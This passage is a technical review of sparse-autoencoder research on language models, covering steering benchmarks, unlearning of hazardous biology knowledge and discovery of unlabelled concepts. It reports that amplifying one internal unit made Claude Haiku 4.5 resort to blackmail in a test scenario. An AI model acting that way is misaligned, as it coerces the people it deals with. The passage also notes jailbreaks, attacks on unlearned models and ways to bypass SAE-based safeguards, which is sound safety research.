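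The latents for neutrality and for presenting multiple perspectives came closer to being useful. They reduced bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. At a steering factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives latent reduced age bias by 17 percent and the overall bias score by about 3 percent, without making the answers less accurate.

Anthropic had chosen the latents by reading the text that activates them, and concluded that this text doesn't reliably predict how they affect the output. The tests also had weaknesses, since the team estimated each answer rate from only ten samples per question and steered the model while it read the question as well as while it answered.

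The team also ran a small comparison with prompting. Claude chose anti-abortion answers 12.8 percent of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 83 percent of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion. The same two prompts moved anti-immigration answers from 16.3 to 51.5 percent. The unintended shift was about half as large as the intended one, roughly the same proportion as with the anti-abortion latent. Some of this spillover may occur because opinions on the two subjects tend to go together in the training text, not because of a fault in the latent. Anthropic called the comparison between steering and prompting "not clear-cut".

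### AxBench

In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, testing SAEs against prompting, fine-tuning and several other methods. It used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer.

Each concept in the benchmark was a description of a Gemma Scope latent, written by a language model and taken from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Wu and colleagues steered with the latent that the description belonged to. This may favour SAEs, but only if the descriptions are right.

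Methods that learn from examples received 144 examples for each concept. Half were responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half were Gemma's ordinary responses. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling Gemma to work the concept into its answers, and the researchers put the instruction before each request.

They drew ten everyday requests per concept and tried 14 steering factors. Five requests served to choose the best factor for that concept, and the other five provided the score. GPT-4o-mini judged each response from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it related to the request, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

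score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0.

In one example, the request was to explain natural selection and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". Steering Gemma with a latent produced a response that said natural selection "was a resounding success!" and praised the enthusiasm of the participants. The judge rated it 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, which gives a harmonic mean of 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5), or 1.2. Prompting produced a response that compared natural selection to an artist at work and explained how birds' beaks evolve. Its ratings on the same criteria were 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5.

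The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is measured by AUROC on passages with and without the concept.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent matched by description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
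| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weights. Difference-in-means finds a direction by subtracting the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive examples, as Templeton and colleagues' probes did. ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues, also uses a single direction, but trains it both to detect the concept and to make responses containing that concept more likely.

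The SAE's average score of 0.165 means that at most one steered response in six scored above zero, because the lowest possible nonzero score is 1, for a response with three component scores of 1. Prompting did better than the latent on 94.5 percent of concepts, counting ties as half. Prompting's score also rose with model size, from about 0.71 on Gemma 2 2B to 1.07 on 9B, while the SAE's score hardly changed.

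Wu and colleagues got these results by adding the latent's direction. When they clamped the latent instead, the average fell to 0.088. The drop is odd, since the two edits should be identical wherever the latent is off, and Wu and colleagues don't explain it.

Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than latents. A probe's weights can include terms that only cancel out interference from other concepts. These terms help the probe detect its concept, but they add irrelevant content when a researcher steers by adding the weights to the model's activations.

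### Three possible faults

A low steering score can have at least three causes. The latent may be faulty, because its direction mixes several concepts or has little influence on the output. The label may be wrong, so the judge checks for one concept while the latent produces another. Or both may be accurate, but researchers chose the latent for what it detects when another would have steered better.

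AxBench's detection results suggest that many labels were wrong. A latent with an accurate label should detect the labelled concept well, but the average AUROC was only 0.695. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples instead of the labels to choose the best latent for each concept, the average rose to 0.917. They acknowledged that poor labels partly explained the SAEs' results, since Neuronpedia's labels tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

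The detection score of 0.917 is less impressive than it seems, because a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.914, so the passages evidently contained easy verbal clues. Fixing the match between concept and latent in this way improved detection but not steering, where the average score was 0.157.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attributed poor steering results to the choice of latent. They argued that some latents mainly track the model's input, while others mainly influence its output, and that only the second group is useful for steering.

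To tell them apart, they first find the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most, by passing the direction straight to the model's final step, which turns activations into next-token predictions. Then they compute two scores. For the input score, they take the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly and calculate the share that are among those 20. For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and turn the latent up strongly. The score is high if one of the 20 then becomes a likely next token.

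One latent fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". A latent for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess. At too high a strength, the model repeated "hair".

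Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both, so a search for latents that fire on a concept will often find ones that can't produce it.

They then reran AxBench's steering test on the 9B model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The last two rows give AxBench's original results for other methods.

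| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which makes SAEs competitive with methods that need labelled data. But much of the increase came from the rerun. Selection itself multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

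The rerun used different requests and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also averaged each of the three ratings over the five responses before taking the harmonic mean, which can raise the score but never lower it. For example, if one response ignores the concept and gets 0, 2 and 2, and another ignores the request and gets 2, 0 and 2, each scores 0 on its own. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2, even though neither response both used the concept and followed the request. The SAE scores from the rerun are therefore not directly comparable with AxBench's scores for other methods.

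Selection also removes concepts from the test. In the sample from all layers, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60 percent of latents. The higher average covers only the concepts whose latents passed the threshold, whereas prompting was scored on all 500. Someone who needs an excluded concept has to find another latent or use another method. Still, the output score needs no labelled data and takes about six seconds per latent to compute, so it is an easy way to avoid latents that won't work.

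Other selection methods have also helped. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned up one latent at a time and kept those that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token, in either direction. On Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with Arad and colleagues' method and 0.328 with Wang and colleagues' method. On Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 0.142, 0.255 and 0.289. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.5 percent over the earlier method, but the gains calculated from their average scores for the three models range from 13 to 41 percent. They also tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept whichever steered best, which somewhat inflates the scores.

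Latents for steering are commonly chosen because their activity correlates best with the desired behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that these were not reliably the best for steering. Other latents with directions similar to a linear probe's often steered about as well. The paper therefore suggests including related latents when an SAE has split the concept among them.

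### Readability as a guide

Wang and colleagues tested the common assumption that a latent with a clear meaning would also be good for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score and an AxBench-style steering score, then checked whether the SAEs ranked in the same order on both.

Kendall's tau is 1 if the two orders agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here it was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 65 percent of pairs of SAEs, the one with the more readable latents also steered better, against 50 percent by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among the least sparse.

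Wang and colleagues then compared each SAE's readability with how much it gained from their selection method, and found almost no relationship (tau = −0.069). They concluded that readability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the latents that steer best. Their test doesn't quite support this, because it used the percentage gain instead of the steering score after selection, and the percentage gain tends to be smaller for an SAE that already steered well.

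In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner explained why two units with similar descriptions can have different effects. Working at Anthropic, they used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but reconstruct the outputs of several layers instead of a single activation. They presented the work as preliminary.

When asked for the colour of grass, the model activated two units that both fired on "green" and promoted green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the second had no effect. Goel and colleagues found that the first feeds into later units for naming colours, and the second into later units for writing colours as numerical codes. When they asked for green's numerical code, suppressing the second unit changed the answer to the code for blue. The second unit's label,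 "green", was roughly right but too broad to predict when suppressing it would change the answer.

To test whether this information helps in general, they built ten groups of three to five similar-looking units. In each group, only one unit changed the answer to a given question, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the units by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right unit first, and guessing would give 0.5. It scored 0.446 from the standard descriptions, barely better than guessing, and 0.355 when it could also see the later connections, a modest improvement.

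The same method helped pick out one of several units related to desperation. When the researchers amplified that unit, Claude Haiku 4.5 used blackmail in a test scenario where it normally refuses. None of the other units had this effect.

### Relabelling the latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) gave the strongest defence of the latents themselves in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with labels based on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball".

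For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a latent fired, and predicted a tag whenever the share passed a threshold. They scored each pair of latent and tag by how accurate these predictions were, adjusting the score so that common and rare tags could be compared. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs.

They clamped these latents in Gemma 2 9B and scored the responses with AxBench's method. For tags from several of the 11 sites, the average score was close to AxBench's LoRA result, about 0.6 for this model. Prompting with the same tags still scored higher. But on the concept rating alone, the latents scored almost as high as prompting, so much of the gap came from less fluent or less relevant responses.

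In one example, with a latent for alcohol turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. This response scored 1.5. In another, with a latent for China turned up, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this response 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

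The judge scored some responses too low. For example, steering with a latent for Spain made Gemma write a Spanish comment in a piece of code, but the judge marked the concept as absent. Jørgensen and Hansen also asked a small group of Danish students to rate responses. The students gave higher scores than the judge on some ratings, but the trial gave no clear evidence that the judge was biased for or against particular steering methods.

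These results show that Gemma Scope contains many latents that can steer well towards simple topics, but not that SAEs would match LoRA on AxBench, because Jørgensen and Hansen started with latents and tags that matched well instead of 500 concepts chosen in advance. The LoRA score also came from AxBench's original concepts, which are often long and awkward. Since prompting did better on the simpler tags, LoRA might have too. The method also failed to steer well on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs.

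In control experiments, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with the latents their method had selected but used the original Neuronpedia descriptions for scoring. These latents still did better than random ones, so part of the improvement came from choosing better latents and not from the new labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Latents that match a common topic well may tend to be good at steering towards it.

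Together with AxBench, this suggests that all three faults are real. Poor labels and poor selection account for a large part of the SAEs' poor result, but filtering by output score confirms that many latents have little direct effect on the words their directions favour, and relabelling those latents will not make them useful for steering. Neither labels nor selection explain why the anti-abortion latent, which did what its label suggested, also changed answers about immigration.

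### Whether prompting is a fair rival

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because companies train chat models to follow instructions. AxBench's task suits prompting particularly well, because the prompt tells the model to include a concept even where it seems out of place, and the judge rewards responses that include the concept and stay on the subject. Instruction tuning gives models extensive training on this kind of request, but doesn't train them to respond well when a vector with a large norm is added to their activations.

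This doesn't matter to someone who just wants the model to mention a concept. Prompting gives better results, takes no SAE training, works with concepts that no latent represents, and makes use of the model's existing training in following instructions.

Comparing latents with other single directions is a better test of whether SAEs find good directions than comparing them with prompting. Difference-in-means scored 0.239 in AxBench, against 0.165 for latents, a much smaller gap than the one with prompting. ReFT-r1 scored 0.543 by adding one direction at the same layer, so the limits of steering with a single direction don't explain the low score for latents. ReFT-r1 had an advantage because it was trained directly to steer, using labelled examples, while an SAE learns only to reconstruct activations. But those examples cost less than one cent per concept, so anyone who knows which concept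 they want can easily afford them.

AxBench also doesn't test prompting against users who try to override the instruction, and Wu and colleagues note that jailbreaks can get around prompts. They add that prompting gives little insight into why a model behaves as it does. Prompting is also not always the best way to change more general behaviour. In *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues), steering with directions computed from labelled examples of social bias reduced bias more than prompting did. Those directions did not come from SAEs, so the result supports steering in general more than it supports latents.

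Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled" damage to the model, which makes it less attractive for a product. They still see a use for it in research, to test whether a latent's label is right. A latent that fires on posts about baseball might be firing because of some quirk of those posts. But if turning it up makes the model write about baseball in answer to unrelated questions, the label "baseball" is much more likely to be correct. Prompting can't provide this evidence because it doesn't single out a particular latent.

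## Removing knowledge and suppressing behaviour

Ideally, unlearning would produce a model that matches one trained without the unwanted material. Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much, so researchers alter the existing one and test it with questions about both the targeted knowledge and other subjects.

A model that lacks the knowledge should score about 25 percent on multiple-choice questions with four options. A much lower score suggests that the model is refusing to answer or avoiding the right option, which it can only do if some part of the system still detects the subject. Even a score of 25 percent doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because rewording the questions or training the model a little more may bring it back.

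It is hard to tell what standard unlearning methods have changed in the weights. SAEs seemed to offer more precision, because a researcher could read the text that activates a few latents, switch those latents off and leave the rest of the model alone.

### Hazardous biology questions

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested this idea on two small chat models, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B. They used the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark that serves as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for Gemma 2B.

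Some of the questions that passed this filter still require little biology. Given only the answer options, Gemma 2B picked the right one in every ordering for 39 of the 172 questions. The longest option is correct in 42 percent of the full set, so a model can do fairly well just by choosing it.

To choose latents, Farrell and colleagues measured how often each one fired on text related to biological weapons and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded latents that fired on more than about 1 percent of the Wikipedia tokens, then chose the remaining ones that fired most often on the hazardous text. Whenever a chosen latent fired, they set its activation to a fixed value.

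They first tried this with a single latent for evolution and natural selection, on a question about antibiotic resistance. Setting the latent to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct option a probability above 0.99. Setting it to −5 changed little. Between −10 and −15 the probability began to fall, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong option a probability above 0.99. Its answers to unrelated questions did not get worse even at −30.

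If the latent has strength 5 on some token, setting it to zero moves the activation by 5 units along the latent's direction, and setting it to −20 moves it by 25. Setting it to zero removes only this latent's contribution, so other latents, and the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, may still carry enough information for the model to answer. A negative value pushes the activation somewhere the latent never takes it in ordinary text, since latents can't have negative strengths. So the method that worked was closer to steering the model away from a subject than to deleting a piece of knowledge.

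The effect also depended on the order of the answer choices. With this latent clamped, the model answered the question incorrectly in 19 of the 24 possible orders. For other latents and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24. A model that had lost the knowledge should answer incorrectly in at least 18.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

Clamping one latent affects only some questions, so Farrell and colleagues also clamped 10, 20 or 50 at once in Gemma 2 2B. They compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method then among the strongest available. RMU trains a few layers so that hazardous text produces large activations in a random direction, while activations on ordinary text stay the same.

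Both methods could lower the hazardous-biology score by similar amounts. Clamping did more damage to the model's performance on questions about history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but less to its predictions on ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to change a great deal for the approach to succeed. Their test later became one of SAEBench's measures.

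RMU was a strong baseline, but it didn't cleanly remove knowledge either. After RMU training, Gemma 2B chose option A on 62 percent of the questions. Farrell and colleagues also cite earlier work that recovered much of the lost knowledge by deleting a single direction from the RMU model's activations.

Clamping leaves the knowledge in place because it doesn't change the weights. Farrell and colleagues tested whether the choice of latents mattered, or whether any large disturbance on biology text would have the same effect. They still intervened only when the chosen latents were active, but pushed the activation along the directions of random latents instead. This worked much less well in Gemma 2 2B but just as well in Gemma 2B, so in Gemma 2B the chosen latents served only to detect when to intervene.

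### Regular expressions in generated code

Two months later, SAEs beat their baselines at suppressing a behaviour. Benchify, a start-up, used a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to find bugs. The tests were more reliable when they avoided regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but the model kept using them. Putting more emphasis in the prompt on avoiding them made the model neglect other instructions.

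*Sieve*, by Tilde Research and SAEBench's first author, Adam Karvonen, used latents that fire on regular expressions. The best version pushed the activation away from such a latent's direction only where the latent was active. The team compared several SAE methods with linear probes and with steering vectors computed from contrasting examples. It reported that the SAE methods were "Pareto dominant", meaning that no baseline offered a better trade-off between the outcomes measured.

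A company had actually faced this problem, and the comparison included supervised directions, which had beaten latents in AxBench. Prompting was also a weaker baseline than in AxBench because the prompt already contained a long list of requirements, while in AxBench it had only one concept to convey.

Smith and colleagues nevertheless counted the result among successes in "somewhat niche or contrived settings". They thought regular expressions were probably a simple enough concept for SAEs to capture easily. The probes also depended on example data that the researchers had generated themselves. Code samples that differ only in whether they use regular expressions are tricky to collect, and better data might have produced better probes.

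A much simpler alternative is to search the generated code for regular expressions, discard any output that contains them and ask the model to try again. The developers had not considered this baseline, but expected it to do well. If the model breaks the rule 10 percent of the time, it needs 1.11 attempts on average. More rules require more attempts, and with 20 independent rules, each broken 10 percent of the time, the average rises to about 8.2. But Benchify needed to enforce only one rule, and it did not put the SAE method into production.

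### Intervening only when the subject comes up

Clamping a latent wherever it fires causes side effects when it fires on harmless text. Several later methods therefore intervene only when a further condition holds.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried two versions of clamping on the base Gemma 2 2B model. One raises the strength a latent must reach before the method clamps it. The other forces a single latent labelled "refusal" to −500 when any of ten biology latents passes a threshold. This second version lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 58.6 to 27.2 percent, while RMU lowered it to 31.5 percent. But the second version also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 57.1 to 53.5 percent, while RMU caused no loss.

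Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two outcomes in one score by multiplying the share of general knowledge kept by the share of hazardous knowledge lost, both measured above guessing. The refusal method scores 0.82 and RMU scores 0.81, practically a tie. The comparison also slightly favours the SAE, because the researchers used harmless biology text to choose latents but only Wikipedia text to train RMU. It is also unclear why the refusal method works. Forcing a refusal latent to a negative value should make refusals less likely, so the large change may simply be disrupting the model. When the researchers attacked the modified model with optimised prompts, it produced gibberish.

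Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, got a much clearer advantage by using the whole prompt to decide whether to intervene. They select about 20 latents that are much more active on the unwanted material than on other text. For each prompt, they calculate the share of tokens on which at least one of these latents fires, and they set a threshold that only about 5 percent of ordinary passages exceed. If a prompt exceeds it, they clamp all the selected latents to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise they change nothing.

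The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B on questions that the original model answered correctly in every order, so that model scores 100. For each method, they report the settings that removed as much hazardous knowledge as possible while keeping at least 99 percent of the score on other subjects.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 |
| Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2 | 99.0 |
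| Clamping after checking the prompt | 29.6 | 99.3 |

The check on the prompt accounts for much of the gain. Without it, strong clamping removed the hazardous knowledge but also damaged knowledge of other subjects. A linear probe could perform the same check, and probes usually detect subjects more accurately than latents do, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Muhamed and colleagues beat a strong method that changes the model's weights, but they didn't show that the detector needed an SAE.

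The questions on other subjects are also an easy test of precision. They cover history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so a method that blocked nearly all biology would still score well. For the cybersecurity version, the researchers replaced the computer science questions with biology ones, which again avoids testing a closely related subject. In a more convincing test, the team trained a model on the Harry Potter books, then tried to remove its knowledge of them while keeping its knowledge from a fan encyclopedia about the same stories. The score for knowledge of the books fell by 95 percent, and the score for the encyclopedia rose slightly. The model's tendency to reproduce the books word for word fell by only 45 percent.

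In one variant, the researchers searched Neuronpedia's descriptions of latents for "Biology" and took the 20 most relevant latents, instead of collecting hazardous text. This still beat RMU, although they found the best threshold by trying several. A probe can't be built from descriptions alone because it needs examples.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether further training on the hazardous questions would restore the knowledge. They assumed that an attacker could fine-tune the model through a company's service but could not switch off the SAE. The RMU model relearned quickly. The original model with the SAE check relearned more slowly, and the RMU model with the check stayed near 25 percent. This protection came from outside the weights, so an attacker who could run the model without the SAE would bypass it.

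### A detector that answers "I don't know"

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) takes the conditional approach further by replacing clamping with a linear classifier trained on latents from selected layers. The classifier's inputs are how often each latent fires, its highest activation, and its highest activation in the first 64 tokens of the response. When the classifier detects the unwanted subject, the system answers "I don't know".

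On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, this lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 1B from 32 percent to 0, while general knowledge fell by 1.4 percentage points. RMU, the best weight-changing baseline on these measures, lowered accuracy to 25.7 percent and general knowledge by 2.5 points. A model would get about 25.7 percent by guessing, and Gemma started only about seven points above that, so there was little knowledge to remove. If scores below the guessing level don't count as further removal, the advantage over RMU is about one point of general knowledge.

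Li and colleagues also tested whether the methods make a model forget facts or only hide them. They compared the answers each method produced about invented authors with those of a model trained without the relevant facts. A score of 100 percent means that a statistical test finds no difference. No method came close. The four methods that change the model's weights scored between 1.4 and 3.7 percent, and the detector scored 0.01 percent.

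The detector withstood repeated questioning, rewritten prompts and further training of the model, and accuracy never rose above 0.25 percent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights can remove it. They compared it only with methods that change the weights, though a more natural comparison would be with a linear probe or a separate text classifier that triggers the same "I don't know" response.

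The latents did help explain the classifier's mistakes. Some false alarms came from a latent that fired on confident openings such as "The correct answer is". These openings were common in the hazardous examples, so the classifier had partly learned a style of answering instead of the subject.

### Using latents to guide fine-tuning

Other methods use the SAE only during training and build the change into the weights, so there is no separate component to remove. *CRISP* (2025) selects latents that are more active on the target text than on other text, then trains the model to keep them inactive on the target text. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses latents to define the directions relevant to a topic and trains the model to move its activations on that topic into the remaining directions.

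In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) try to make a model process a famous person's name as it would an unfamiliar person's name. Earlier research had found latents that distinguish the two cases. A latent that fires on 70 percent of familiar names and 10 percent of invented ones scores 0.6. Yamashita and colleagues call latents that score above 0.4 "known" and those that score below −0.4 "unknown".

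They then train the model on the target name. If p is a latent's value before the SAE sets negative values to zero, each known latent adds max(p + 1, 0) to the loss and each unknown latent adds max(1 − p, 0). For example, a known latent at 3 adds 4. Known latents add nothing at −1 or below, and unknown latents add nothing at 1 or above, so the loss can reach zero, where training stops changing the model. Gradient ascent, a common alternative that trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, has no such stopping point and can ruin the model's output.

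The team tested removing knowledge about 100 well-known people from two larger models. On Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers about the person fell from 81.1 to 46.8 percent, compared with 56.9 percent for the best version of RMU. On Gemma 2 9B, they fell from 80.1 to 57.1 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for the best baseline, a form of gradient ascent. Knowledge of other subjects fell by less than two points in both cases.

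The baselines were reasonably strong. The researchers tried three versions each of RMU, gradient ascent and a gentler method related to it, and stopped all of them before they did much damage. But none had the same goal as the SAE method. Training the model to move the name's activation towards the average activation for invented names would need no SAE and would show whether the latents add anything.

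Much of the knowledge also survived. Llama still answered 56.3 percent of the questions correctly when the prompts were designed to get around the unlearning. With their method, Yamashita and colleagues found fewer words associated with the person in the activation at the end of the name, whereas gradient ascent left these words almost unchanged even after the model stopped giving correct answers. This reduction is better evidence of a change inside the model than a low test score. However, they measured it at the same token that the training altered. The facts may remain in the weights, and a prompt that describes the person without using the name could still retrieve them.

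### Image generation

Smith and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful about image generators, and listed unlearning in these models among the "signs of life" for SAEs. *SAeUron* (2025) uses an SAE for unlearning in Stable Diffusion, which produces a picture by removing random noise in many small steps. The SAE learns from activations at every step, with each position in the image as a separate example. To suppress a concept, the method selects the latents most specific to it and multiplies their strengths by a negative number while the model generates the image. For example, a multiplier of −2 changes a latent's strength from 3 to −6.

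As in Farrell and colleagues' experiments, the intervention pushes the model away from the concept instead of only switching the latents off, and the weights still contain everything needed to draw it. The intervention may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but such a company could also hide the concept from users without an SAE, by running a classifier on each finished picture and withholding those that show the concept.

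## Finding what nobody had labelled

Probing, steering and unlearning all start from a concept that someone has already chosen. A linear probe can detect only a concept for which someone has collected examples, but a researcher can search an SAE's latents for something nobody expected. This is the strongest defence of SAEs, and most of the negative results do little to weaken it, because researchers chose the concept before running those tests.

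Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue for this division of labour in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They point out that a probing or steering test takes a concept as its input, while a search produces one as its output. By "unknown" they mean only that the researcher could not have named the answer beforehand. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

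They also explain why flawed latents do less harm in a search. If a latent that misses half of all headlines about protests still leads a researcher to suspect that such headlines get more clicks, the researcher can test this without the latent, by having a language model label every headline for protests. This argument doesn't cover concepts that have no latent at all. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of London boroughs in their largest SAE, and someone searching for an unknown concept can't tell that its latent is missing.

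Peng and colleagues give two main examples. One, generating hypotheses from text, comes from research that many of them worked on. The other comes from research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. The model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". A unit for "rabbit", found with a method closely related to SAEs, was already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before it began the second. Further experiments that altered the model's activations supported this.

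Peng and colleagues don't rule out using SAEs for known concepts. They also concede that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts could accept their distinction and still see little reason for more SAE research.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave an early example in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore score perfectly by learning gender instead of profession, and no one could have detected the mistake from the labels.

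The researchers first estimated how much each latent contributed to the classifier's answers. Switching off each latent in turn would have taken too long, so they used gradients, which measure how fast the result changes as a latent's strength changes. If a latent has strength z and gradient g, switching it off changes the result by about −g × z. For example, switching off a latent with strength 4 and gradient 0.5 lowers the result by about 2. Because the gradient can vary as the strength falls from z to zero, they combined its values at ten points.

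This left 67 latents. The researchers read the text that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Many of the 55 related to gender, such as those that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
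|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Latents removed by hand | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Latents removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Gender accuracy shows how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50 is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest profession accuracy. Concept bottleneck probing is an existing method that classifies a text only by how similar its activation is to a list of concept vectors.

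Removing latents and retraining worked almost as well as training on balanced data, even though the method used no balanced data. The researchers tried the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose neurons, which gave the neurons an unfair advantage, the result was much worse. Being able to interpret the latents made a practical difference here.

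A better neuron baseline may now be available. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE latents. They also built a method for tracing computations through the neurons.

Marks and colleagues also knew about the gender cue in advance, because they had put it there themselves. Anyone who suspected gender could address the problem without an SAE, for instance by deleting names and pronouns from the biographies. The SAE is supposed to help a person with no such suspicion, who would see what the latents had in common. That seems likely, since 55 of the 67 latents were irrelevant to the task, but the experiment didn't test it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the procedure with SAEs specialised for a narrower kind of text and reported a further gain of 1.7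 percent in profession accuracy. But it chose which latents to remove using the balanced data, not the human judgement that makes the method relevant to discovery.

### Hypotheses from labelled text

Social scientists often have thousands of texts, each with an outcome, such as headlines and their clicks, and want to know what in the text predicts the outcome. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduces a tool for this called HypotheSAEs. It trains an SAE on embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text, instead of on a chatbot's activations. A regression with an L1 penalty then picks out the latents that best predict the outcome. A language model describes each one, and the description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more engagement".

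A latent may predict the outcome well while its description does not. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much the description can lose. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the gap between the average outcome of texts that have a property and those that don't. Then

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − (1 − r)/q

Here r measures how well the description fits. It is the smaller of two shares: the share of matching texts that activate the latent, and the share of activating texts that match the description. The value q is the smaller of the share of texts that don't match the description and the share that don't activate the latent, and it is close to 1 for rare concepts.

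Suppose q is 0.98 and the average outcome is 0.65 when a latent fires and 0.45 when it doesn't, so S is 0.20. If r is 0.95, the description must separate the texts by at least 0.15. If r is 0.80, the bound falls just below zero, so no separation is guaranteed. Automated descriptions are often no more accurate than that, so researchers still need to test each hypothesis on new data.

On three real datasets, 45 of the tool's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. In congressional speeches, for example, discussing illegal immigration predicted a Republican speaker, and criticising tax breaks for the wealthy predicted a Democrat. The tool was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods based on language models. One pass through the SAE measures how strongly every latent fires on a text, whereas a language model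 has to check each concept separately.

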